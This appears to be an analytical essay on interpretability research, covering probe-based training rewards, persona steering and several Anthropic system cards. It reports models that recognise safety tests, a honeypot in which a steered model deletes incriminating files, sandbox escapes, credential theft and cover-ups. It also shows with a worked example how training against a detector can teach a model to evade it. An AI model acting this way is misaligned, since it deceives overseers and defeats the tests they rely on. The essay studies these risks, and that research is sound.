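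Both methods also blocked harmless learning. Grant and colleagues wrote all the malicious answers in capital letters to see whether a model could learn the capitals without the malice. The unprotected model used capitals 99.4% of the time and the steered one 50.8%. Stronger steering stopped nearly all the malice, along with the capitals. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own data would be paying for the kind of harmless learning that these methods blocked.

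Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) independently tested the method in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. Chen and Arditi had recommended it because it preserved scores on a test of general knowledge. Tang and colleagues also measured whether steered models still refused dangerous requests. They fine-tuned three models on data that encouraged hallucination (stating false things as fact) or sycophancy, while steering against the same trait at various strengths.

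Steering against hallucination hardly worked. Even at the greatest strength, all three models still scored at least 70% for hallucination. But it greatly strengthened their refusals. On a standard set of attacks, the success rate fell from 72.3% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 61% to 22% for Llama 3.1 8B. The training data had weakened the models' refusals, and steering apparently undid much of that damage. Steering against sycophancy had smaller, mixed effects. The success rate of attacks on the Llama model rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while results on a different safety test improved.

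Each result comes from a single training run, so the smaller changes may be noise. The large ones suggest that the direction researchers had labelled "hallucination" had more to do with refusing than with making things up. Here the unintended effect improved safety, but a developer who checked only the trait and the model's general knowledge would have missed it, and would also miss one that reduced safety.

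### Rewarding a model according to a probe

Goodfire has made the boldest commercial promises about training. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that the company raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation in early 2026 and announced a research programme called "intentional design" at the same time. In *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, an interview by the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, Goodfire's founder, Eric Ho, describes the aim as designing a neural network intentionally instead of growing it from data.

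An outside test of *Autosteer*, an earlier Goodfire tool that picks features and adjusts them while a model is running, gives some reason for caution. *Mind the Coherence Gap* compared Autosteer with plain instructions on ten goals and two Llama models, and concluded that instructions were cheaper and more reliable. That test doesn't bear on training, where Goodfire's main evidence concerns hallucination.

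Checking a long answer for false claims takes a lot of work, because somebody has to look each one up. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) tried to use a model's own activations to do most of this checking. They used Gemma 3 12B, a Google model that anyone can download, and about 20,000 questions that call for long factual answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger Google model, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers and searched the web to check them. The researchers then trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts from Gemma's activations.

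During reinforcement learning, a probe flags a doubtful claim, and Gemma keeps, withdraws or corrects it in a separate conversation. Another probe then estimates the probability that the withdrawal or correction solved the problem. Gemma's reward is this probability multiplied by scores from the original version of Gemma for legibility and staying on topic.

Prasad and colleagues report that the result is 58% less likely to hallucinate than the original model. Out of every 100 false claims that the original would have made, the 58 that disappear break down as follows:

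- 10 because the retrained model makes fewer false claims when left alone.
- 35 because corrections inserted into an answer make the rest of the answer more careful.
- 13 because Gemma corrects or withdraws the claim itself.

A customer who installed the retrained model without the probes would therefore see a fall of 10%. The original model, with the probes and inserted corrections but no retraining, showed a fall of about 31%. The 58% figure requires the probes, a condition that appears in the paper's abstract but not in its list of contributions.

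Even so, the probes detected information that Gemma couldn't report. When the researchers used the probes to pick the best of 256 corrections, the pick was correct nearly 15 percentage points more often than when they relied on the original Gemma's own grades from 1 to 10. Prasad and colleagues put the cost of computing rewards for 300 training steps at about $3,800 with the probes, against $344,000 if Gemini did the checking. A small language model trained on Gemini's verdicts would be a tougher comparison. Developers have long used separate reward models of this kind, and many of them have a final layer very similar to a probe.

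Gemini graded both the training examples and the final results, so any mistakes it made consistently would have gone unnoticed, though the researchers checked some of its grades by hand. They also checked whether the retrained Gemma had simply become vaguer, and found that it made as many factual claims per answer as before. Its scores on ten standard tests stayed close to the original's, with the largest fall being two points, on general knowledge. Repeated corrections occasionally turned an answer into bad text.

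### When a model learns to satisfy the detector

Amodei's warning against training a production model on the results of a "brain scan" applies directly to this work. Critics call such training "the most forbidden technique" because it can lower a probe's score without removing the behavior the probe is meant to detect. In the toy model, suppose the direction (0.6, 0.8) stands for deceiving the user, and a deceptive answer produces the activations 3 and 4, which the probe scores as 5. If a developer trains the model to score low, the model could stop deceiving people, or it could come to represent the same deception as 4 and −3, which is just as strong but scores 0.6 × 4 − 0.8 × 3 = 0. The developer would see the score fall in both cases.

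Researchers have found that training a model with a lie detector can make it more honest or teach it to evade the detector. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025) concludes that this training is safest when the detector is very accurate and the training keeps the model close to an honest reference model.

A detector can fail even if developers keep it out of training. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) mentions a probe that failed after reinforcement learning that had never targeted it. It also mentions an adversarial test that easily fooled simple probes but not attention probes, which give some tokens more weight than others. Some failures may come from how people build the probes. If a model answers truthfully in every example used to build a probe, the true answer always matches the answer the task calls for, so nobody can tell which one the probe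 has learned to read. The probe may then give wrong readings when the model has a reason to lie, even if training hasn't damaged it.

Goodfire's researchers have several replies. The most concrete is to run the reward probe on a frozen copy of the original model. The copy processes the text the trained model writes, and the copy's activations determine the reward. The trained model therefore can't raise its reward just by changing its own activations. It can get an undeserved reward only by writing text that produces misleading activations in the copy. Prasad and colleagues found that the probe worked about as well on the trained model's activations as on the original's, but they made that comparison in a single run and acknowledge that more training might change the result.

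Hallucination is also an easy case, because a model can usually earn the reward by withdrawing a doubtful claim, which is simpler than learning to write a false one that looks well corrected. Deception could be harder, because other parts of training may reward results that the model can get only by cheating. Becoming honest would then reduce the model's reward from those parts, and learning to evade the detector might be easier.

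In Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, co-founder Thomas McGrath gives a more ambitious reply. He says that interventions fail when they work against what the model is learning from the data. For example, when a model trains on arithmetic written in pirate-speak, researchers can break each training update into its effects on labelled features and see that it will make the model both better at arithmetic and more like a pirate. If they delete the pirate direction from the update, the model finds another way to learn pirate-speak. McGrath says that other algorithms can select the arithmetic without this happening. He counts preventative steering among his inspirations, since it supplies from outside what the model would otherwise learn from the data. He wants a language model to make such choices for every training example, using a written set of principles.

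The forum post *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* discusses whether this avoids the problem. Its author thought that choosing among labelled parts of an update was structurally different from punishing bad thoughts, but didn't know whether the difference mattered. A commenter replied that it would matter only if developers could correctly interpret all the parts, because otherwise the pressure would move into those nobody understood. Current evidence favours the reply, because Anthropic's largest sparse autoencoder missed many of the concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, and the hallucination vector had a large effect on refusals.

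McGrath also suggests using one set of interpretability tools for training and another for testing. Training tools must use little compute because they run constantly, while testing tools can be slow and thorough because a company would use them for a single examination before release. He says that this and the other solutions are hypothetical, and that the tools might all share an assumption about how models represent things, in which case training could defeat them together. The argument over whether training with interpretability tools can ever be safe continued on the same forums at least until July 2026, and one contribution was Steven Byrnes's *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*.

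Some safety researchers argue that experiments should continue whichever side is right. They point out that developers already train models on visible behaviour, which is also an imperfect stand-in for what developers want, and that nobody knows in advance how easily a particular detector will break. Critics answer that training against bad behaviour is less dangerous because activations remain as a second check. One of the researchers who favour continuing worries more about regularly retraining the probe, for example every 100 steps, because a model that keeps escaping new probes may end up with activations that no probe can read.

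A sensible rule for training against a detector is to ask how else the developer could find out that the training had failed. The Qwen team's penalty on the Chinese feature is an example of such training, but it does little harm because anyone can count the Chinese characters in the answers. False claims take longer to check, but a person with a search engine can do it. If a model conceals its intentions, the detector might be the only check. So the uses that are easiest to sell are mostly also the safest, and the danger would come from applying the same method to deception because it had worked on hallucination.

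### What customers pay for

Reducing hallucinations helps a company sell its model, and the reduction can be advertised as a single number, but keeping the detector reliable brings in no revenue. If a model learns to evade its detector during training, the detector raises fewer alarms, which looks like success. A company in a hurry could accept that result in good faith. To check it, the company would have to pay for another detector not used in training and compare the two, and it might learn that it had to remove an improvement customers liked.

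It isn't clear how much of this pressure Goodfire faces. Critics suspect that investors who valued Goodfire at $1.25 billion expect it to help the largest AI developers train their models, or to sell itself to one of them. Others think those developers would be poor customers, because they guard their training methods and dislike adding anything to a delicate system. One critic, however, thought that adding a probe's score to reinforcement learning would take only a few days' work. McGrath's essay gives at least equal importance to learning from scientific models, such as those trained on biological data, where a customer wants to know what the model has discovered. But Goodfire has continued to work on training, and in June 2026 published a method for predicting what a model will learn from a dataset before training starts.

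In 2025 OpenAI released a sycophantic version of ChatGPT and had to correct it. Goodfire hopes to sell tools that could help in such cases. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* says that OpenAI's testers had felt something was "off" before the release, and that good interpretability tools might have traced their unease to its causes in time. Potts uses the same episode as evidence of what the field lacks. People noticed the problem in the model's behaviour, found its causes by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the training and instructions, as far as the public knows without needing to examine the model's activations.

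Potts concedes that he has no success story in safety. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risk, he would spend first on large teams trying to make it misbehave, and treat interpretability as a long-term investment for when such tests stop working. He advises the field to win more concrete improvements to models and to "diversify away from AI safety". That is good advice for a field that wants funding and respect, but it makes the long-term investment more fragile. The companies that pay for better models will decide which detectors to train against, and if those detectors stop working, the companies would have to fall back on the tests Potts expects to fail.

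## Interpretability in the safety reports of new models

In September 2025 Anthropic reported an early sign that ordinary safety tests might fail, as Potts expects. Its new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, often recognised when its safety was being tested, so researchers examined its activations to find out how much this distorted the results. Anthropic published the analysis in the model's system card, voluntarily making the kind of disclosure that Amodei wanted the law to require. System cards are a good place to look for interpretability's practical effects, because each one accompanies a decision about whether and how to release a model.

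### Testing a model that suspects a test

Safety testers often use a honeypot, an invented situation that gives a model a motive and an opportunity to misbehave. In one Anthropic honeypot, the model plays a company's AI assistant that has been leaking confidential techniques to students. It learns from emails that a compliance scan will soon uncover the leak and that nobody will log deletions during a maintenance window. A safe model would not delete the incriminating files.

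A safety test result means little if the model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model refused or remarked that it was being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated auditor. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, found that Sonnet 4.5 made unprompted remarks about testing in 16.6% of scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.6% for Claude Opus 4.1. Apollo Research, a non-profit, found that Sonnet 4.5 referred unambiguously to being tested in 58% of its tests, compared with 22% for Opus 4.1.

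Models rarely misbehave in a test when they say they suspect they are being tested. Anthropic could have discarded those conversations and scored the rest, but this works only if a model always states its suspicion. The researchers therefore looked for suspicion that the model did not state.

Researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on activations from the middle of the model and compared an early version of the model with the final one. The feature whose activation rose most on the honeypot prompts was one they labelled "fake or suspicious content". Features for fiction and machine-generated text also rose on several sets of misconduct tests. The features hardly changed on ordinary documents, which served as a control. The honeypot comparison used only the prompts, so the model's own remarks about testing couldn't have caused the rise.

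They also borrowed a method from Goodfire that exaggerates the difference between two models. Before choosing a token, a model gives every candidate a score, and the method replaces it with

amplified score = new score + α × (new score − old score)

where α sets the exaggeration. If "test" scores 2 in Claude Sonnet 4 and 3 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, setting α to 1 raises it to 4. The amplified model identified honeypots more often and earlier, including one that Sonnet 4.5 had played along with. This method needs only the models' output scores, so it gave a similar hint without any attempt to interpret activations.

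The main experiment used steering. The researchers chose fourteen directions that might represent suspicion, suppressed them one at a time, and repeated the tests. Ten of the directions were features. The researchers made the other four by subtracting activations, much as others had made persona vectors. One was the activations for "The following is a fictional scenario" minus those for "The following is a real scenario".

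| Test | Remarks about testing, unsteered | Misconduct, unsteered | Highest misconduct with a direction suppressed | Misconduct by Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 honeypots | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
| 50 research-sabotage prompts | 100% | 0% | a few per cent | over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | – |

With one direction suppressed, the model in the leaking scenario did its routine tasks and then deleted the files. As a good control for whether any strong disturbance would cause this, the researchers suppressed ten random features at the same strength, and none produced misconduct. But 8–9% is the highest of fourteen results, so the direction's real effect is probably somewhat smaller. The steered model also deleted the files without reasoning about it, which is unusual, so the steering may have damaged its judgement as well as removing its suspicion.

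The researchers also checked whether the features mattered without steering. They took ten answers to each honeypot from the earlier version and excluded those that mentioned testing. Among the rest, four of the features predicted bad answers, but only weakly.

Anthropic concluded that recognising tests accounted for some but not all of the model's improvement over its predecessors. It found no sign that the model was trying to fool anyone, and suggested that noticing a test might remind the model of its principles. It proposed making the tests more realistic.

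### What the finding changed

Anthropic explains its decision to release Sonnet 4.5 in terms of the model's capabilities. The company tested how much the model could help with weapons, cyberattacks and AI research, and applied the safeguards it already used for Opus 4.1. The analysis of the model's internals fills 26 of the system card's 65 pages on alignment, but the card describes no way for that analysis to affect or block the release, even if it had found that the safety tests made the model look safer than it was.

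The warning didn't depend on interpretability either. Apollo had studied only the model's behaviour and reasoning when it told Anthropic that it couldn't rule out test recognition as part of the reason for the low rate of deception. Steering added an estimate of how large this effect was. It is hard to get such an estimate by writing a more realistic scenario, because a different result might come from other changes in the scenario and not from the model being less suspicious. The estimate was mostly reassuring, because even the steered model misbehaved no more than older models.

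The Sonnet 4.5 study had a clearer effect on later testing. In the card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which Willison quotes on his blog, Anthropic declined to publish full results from tests of blackmail, attempted murder and framing people for financial crimes. Haiku 4.5 had often said that it was being tested, and the company expected that it recognised the tests even when it didn't say so. Anthropic wrote of the test suite that "we do not trust it to be representative" of real emergencies. The study had made it credible that a model could suspect a test without saying so, and this changed what Anthropic was willing to claim.

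### The costly-signal test

A disclosure is better evidence of candour when it embarrasses the company or delays a product, because a desire for publicity is then a less likely explanation. A company that cared only about its image would gladly announce that it had looked inside its new model and found no hidden goals, whether or not it had searched thoroughly. It would be much less willing to announce that its safety tests had made the model seem better than it was.

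Suppose, for illustration, that a company serious about safety would publish an embarrassing finding 60% of the time, and a company that cares only about its image would do so 10% of the time. A reader who thought the two equally likely at first should be about 86% confident, after seeing such a finding, that the company is serious. If both kinds of company would publish a reassuring finding 90% of the time, seeing one should not change the reader's estimate.

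The Sonnet 4.5 study narrowly passes this test. It brought unwelcome coverage, with Fortune (2025) reporting that the model's awareness of tests could affect its safety and performance. But AISI and Apollo already knew about the behaviour, so hiding it would have been risky, and candour appeals to potential recruits. The steering results also let the company say that the model was still at least as well behaved as its predecessors, a point that Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* repeated.

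### Anthropic's reports in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic published a *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the general public. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the card was 244 pages long and was the company's first for a model without a commercial release. Its interpretability findings were unflattering. According to *Overview*, a summary by hugobowne, features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active while earlier versions of the model broke out of a sandbox (a closed test environment), stole credentials and covered up rule violations.

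Those features could help distinguish a model that deletes a log by mistake from one that deletes it to avoid getting caught, but they may add little when the transcript already shows a cover-up. One label that hugobowne lists is "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A feature with that label doesn't prove that the model feels guilt, just as a feature for lying doesn't prove that the model lies.

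Anthropic gave cybersecurity, not any of this, as its reason for holding the model back. Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Claude Mythos* that the model could have given attackers unknown flaws in essentially all the world's software. Keeping a finished product off the market was costly, so the decision is good evidence that Anthropic took that danger seriously, but it doesn't show that interpretability research had ever stopped a release.

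Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after the Mythos card, comes closest to a direct test of whether a bad interpretability result would delay a release. According to the technology site All Things How, fewer than 1% of conversations in the standard audit mentioned testing. But when Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representations of being tested, deceptive behaviour rose more than it had in earlier models. Anthropic wrote that this needed more work and released the model without fully resolving the question. That may have been reasonable, since a larger increase from a low starting point can still leave a model safer than its predecessors, but the unexplained result wasn't enough to make the company wait.

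In the card for Claude Mythos 5, later in 2026, Anthropic also admitted that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. It wrote that its interpretability analyses indicated the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive". That makes the behaviour look worse, because a model that doesn't know it is breaking a rule might only need clearer instructions.

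By September, in its card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". It attributed the change to its models' behavior in incidents during cybersecurity tests. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, keeps the "low" rating. The main change to the release mentioned in its summary is a temporarily wider margin in the filters against cyberattacks, which Anthropic justifies by the model's capabilities.

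The Opus 5.5 card refers readers to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for the reasoning behind that rating. The report argues from eight main claims, and none of their headings mentions interpretability. If the Sonnet 4.5 card is a guide, interpretability contributes through the "alignment assessment", which supports one of four reasons for believing that a model with severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The report also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

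In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, his November review of the next card, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic conceded that the models' growing capabilities had weakened the argument from the alignment assessment. The company kept its overall conclusion because the other support was more than enough. A bad interpretability result could therefore count against a model without changing the verdict. This may be sound, since an argument with several independent supports should survive the loss of one. Mowshowitz also asks what results on the cybersecurity tests would have changed Anthropic's mind, a question that nobody outside the company can answer for interpretability either.

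Anthropic could set a rule before testing starts. For example, it could promise to postpone a release if suppressing a model's suspicion that it was being tested made it misbehave more often than the previous model did. On the honeypots, Sonnet 4.5 would have passed, misbehaving at most 9% of the time against 11% for Sonnet 4. An early version would have failed, because it misbehaved more often than Sonnet 4 on the same honeypots when some directions in its activations were suppressed. The rule would turn a research finding into a condition for release, and outsiders could see whether the company kept to it.

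The new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Anthropic admitted this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The company named interpretability as one of four kinds of evidence it draws on, along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal use and external testing. Its most striking safety figure came from a behavioural test, in which Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, against 39% for Mythos 5.

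Anthropic released these models on 9 November and began presenting its share offering to investors the next day, which made it riskier to be candid about weaknesses. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to admit weaknesses, so Anthropic's candour is weaker evidence of its motives than it would be at another time.

HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that after its share offering, the company postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the models' weights and raise its alignment standards. Six weeks is a significant sacrifice in this industry. The shares rose 8%, so investors may not have minded, though a newly listed share can rise for many reasons. Amodei said that the decision was a precaution and that no incident or well-founded concern had prompted it, which would mean that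 no interpretability finding had prompted it either.

### What outsiders could check

AISI and Apollo checked Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, and both described their findings as early or preliminary. AISI received its copy on 22 September, about a week before the release. Neither reported looking at the model's activations, so Anthropic is the only source for the steering results. For Mythos 5.2, Help Net Security names AISI, METR and Frontier Design as outside testers. The METR findings that Mowshowitz quotes concern how well the model does AI research.

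Anthropic could allow an outside check of the steering results without handing over the model, by running experiments that a visiting researcher had designed and returning only the results. The visitor might choose the random features for the control, or add directions that Anthropic hadn't thought of. This would partly address Casper's complaint that the company chose its own demonstrations for the 2024 paper.

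OpenAI and Google publish less that outsiders can check. In *GPT 5.5*, Mowshowitz calls OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. He is harsher about Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro in *Claude Opus 4.5*, where he complains that Google often said it had run a test and learned a lot, then withheld the results. He adds that Anthropic's much longer card did the same in several places. Both the OpenAI and Google models have since had successors, and a thin report doesn't show that a company did little interpretability work before release. The Google DeepMind team that put probes into Gemini could have examined its internals without publishing anything. But unpublished findings can't bring a company publicity or help outsiders judge a release.

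Public ratings of AI companies give a little credit for interpretability research. The best known is the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. One of the 33 indicators in its summer 2025 edition covered published technical safety research, with mechanistic interpretability as an example. Anthropic had the highest overall grade, a C+. But the research indicator belonged to the existential safety category, where no company scored above a D because none had a convincing plan for controlling the systems it hoped to build. Funding interpretability would therefore be a poor way for a company to improve its rating.

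### Why a clean result proves little

Several of these reports include reassuring results. Anthropic noted that no feature for deception or secrecy stood out among those that had strengthened during Sonnet 4.5's training, but added that its experiments were "far from airtight". One weakness is that comparing an early version of the model with a later one shows only what changed, so it would miss a tendency to deceive that was already present in the early version and stayed constant.

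Neel Nanda made the general argument in a May 2025 post, *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He was responding to the view, which he found in Amodei's essay and elsewhere, that looking inside models is the one dependable way to detect deception. Nanda runs an interpretability team, so he was arguing against his professional interest. He pointed out that current tools miss some of what a model represents, that researchers can't tell how much they have missed, and that a very capable model might represent things in unexpected ways. He also thought behavioural tests would be unreliable for very capable models, which might recognise that they are being tested. He concluded that no current line of research would deliver high reliability, and that interpretability was worth having as one imperfect safeguard among several.

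Suppose 1 model in 100 is deceptive, and a check of a model's internals catches 60% of deceptive models while wrongly flagging 5% of honest ones. A model that passes still has about a 1 in 240 chance of being deceptive. The check has more than halved the risk, which is useful but not enough to certify the model. A second check of the same quality would lower the chance to about 1 in 560, provided that the two make unrelated mistakes. If both rely on the same sparse autoencoder and it has no feature for the relevant kind of deception, the second check adds almost nothing.

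Researchers can follow up a positive finding more easily than a null result. When Anthropic's researchers found that the "fake or suspicious content" feature had grown stronger, they could suppress it and see what happened. After a null result, they have no feature to suppress. Interpretability is therefore better at raising doubts about a model than at settling them, so it is weaker evidence when a system card uses it to reassure readers.

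### The global workspace paper

On 6 July 2026, Anthropic published research with far more public appeal than anything in its system cards. Gurnee and colleagues (2026) reported in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that Claude keeps a small set of ideas it can reason with and put into words, while most of its computation happens outside that set. They compared this to global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many processes at once.

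Their method, the Jacobian lens, measures how small changes in the activations at one stage of the model affect its eventual output, on average over many texts. Suppose that in the toy model from the beginning, raising the first activation by 1 raises the score of the word "fumes" by 0.6 on average, and raising the second by 1 raises it by 0.8. These are the same as the toy probe's weights, so "fumes" scores 5 for the question about mixing cleaning products. According to the lens, the model would then have fumes "in mind", even if the next word it writes is "never". The researchers call the part of the activations that the lens identifies the J-space.

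Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the version for general readers, begins by distinguishing the thoughts in the reader's own mind that are "consciously accessible" from the processing that isn't. Anthropic also released a video. On the same day, Axios reported in *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* (2026) that the finding gave "fresh ammunition" to the debate about machine consciousness, though it made clear that Anthropic hadn't shown that Claude feels anything. Most readers who remember the story will probably remember it as being about consciousness, just as people who used Golden Gate Claude remembered the bridge.

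Anthropic handled the publicity better than in 2024 in one respect, by inviting outside experts to comment and publishing their commentaries with the paper. Two of the experts, Dehaene and Naccache, are neuroscientists who helped develop global workspace theory. They exchanged several rounds of questions with an Anthropic researcher while the paper was still being revised, partly in response to their queries. Their commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), called the result a landmark. They were well placed to notice a misuse of their theory, but Anthropic had chosen them, and they had reason to welcome evidence for the theory in a new kind of system.

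Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist Anthropic did not choose, was much less impressed. In *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, he complains that the difference between press releases and research is "getting thinner and thinner", and that the paper is too big for anyone to answer quickly. His main objection is that the J-space can't be a testable measure of consciousness. The lens finds representations by their effect on what the model says, so the finding that their contents are reportable follows largely from the search method. The same method could not have found a conscious process that the model was unable to put into words.

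Other readers judged the method separately from the claim about minds. In *No Space Like J-Space*, Mowshowitz called the paper "very cool". Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, reproduced a small example in *J-Space* on a model that anyone can download, and concluded that the result does not show whether Claude has experiences. Outsiders could not reproduce the features of Claude 3 Sonnet in this way.

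The paper embarrassed nobody and delayed nothing, so by the costly-signal test it does little for Anthropic's reputation for candour. It could still matter for safety, because a method that reads ideas a model doesn't write down is close to what the testers of Sonnet 4.5 needed. The lens works on public models, so independent researchers could train such a model to recognise tests without mentioning them, then measure how often the lens detects this recognition.
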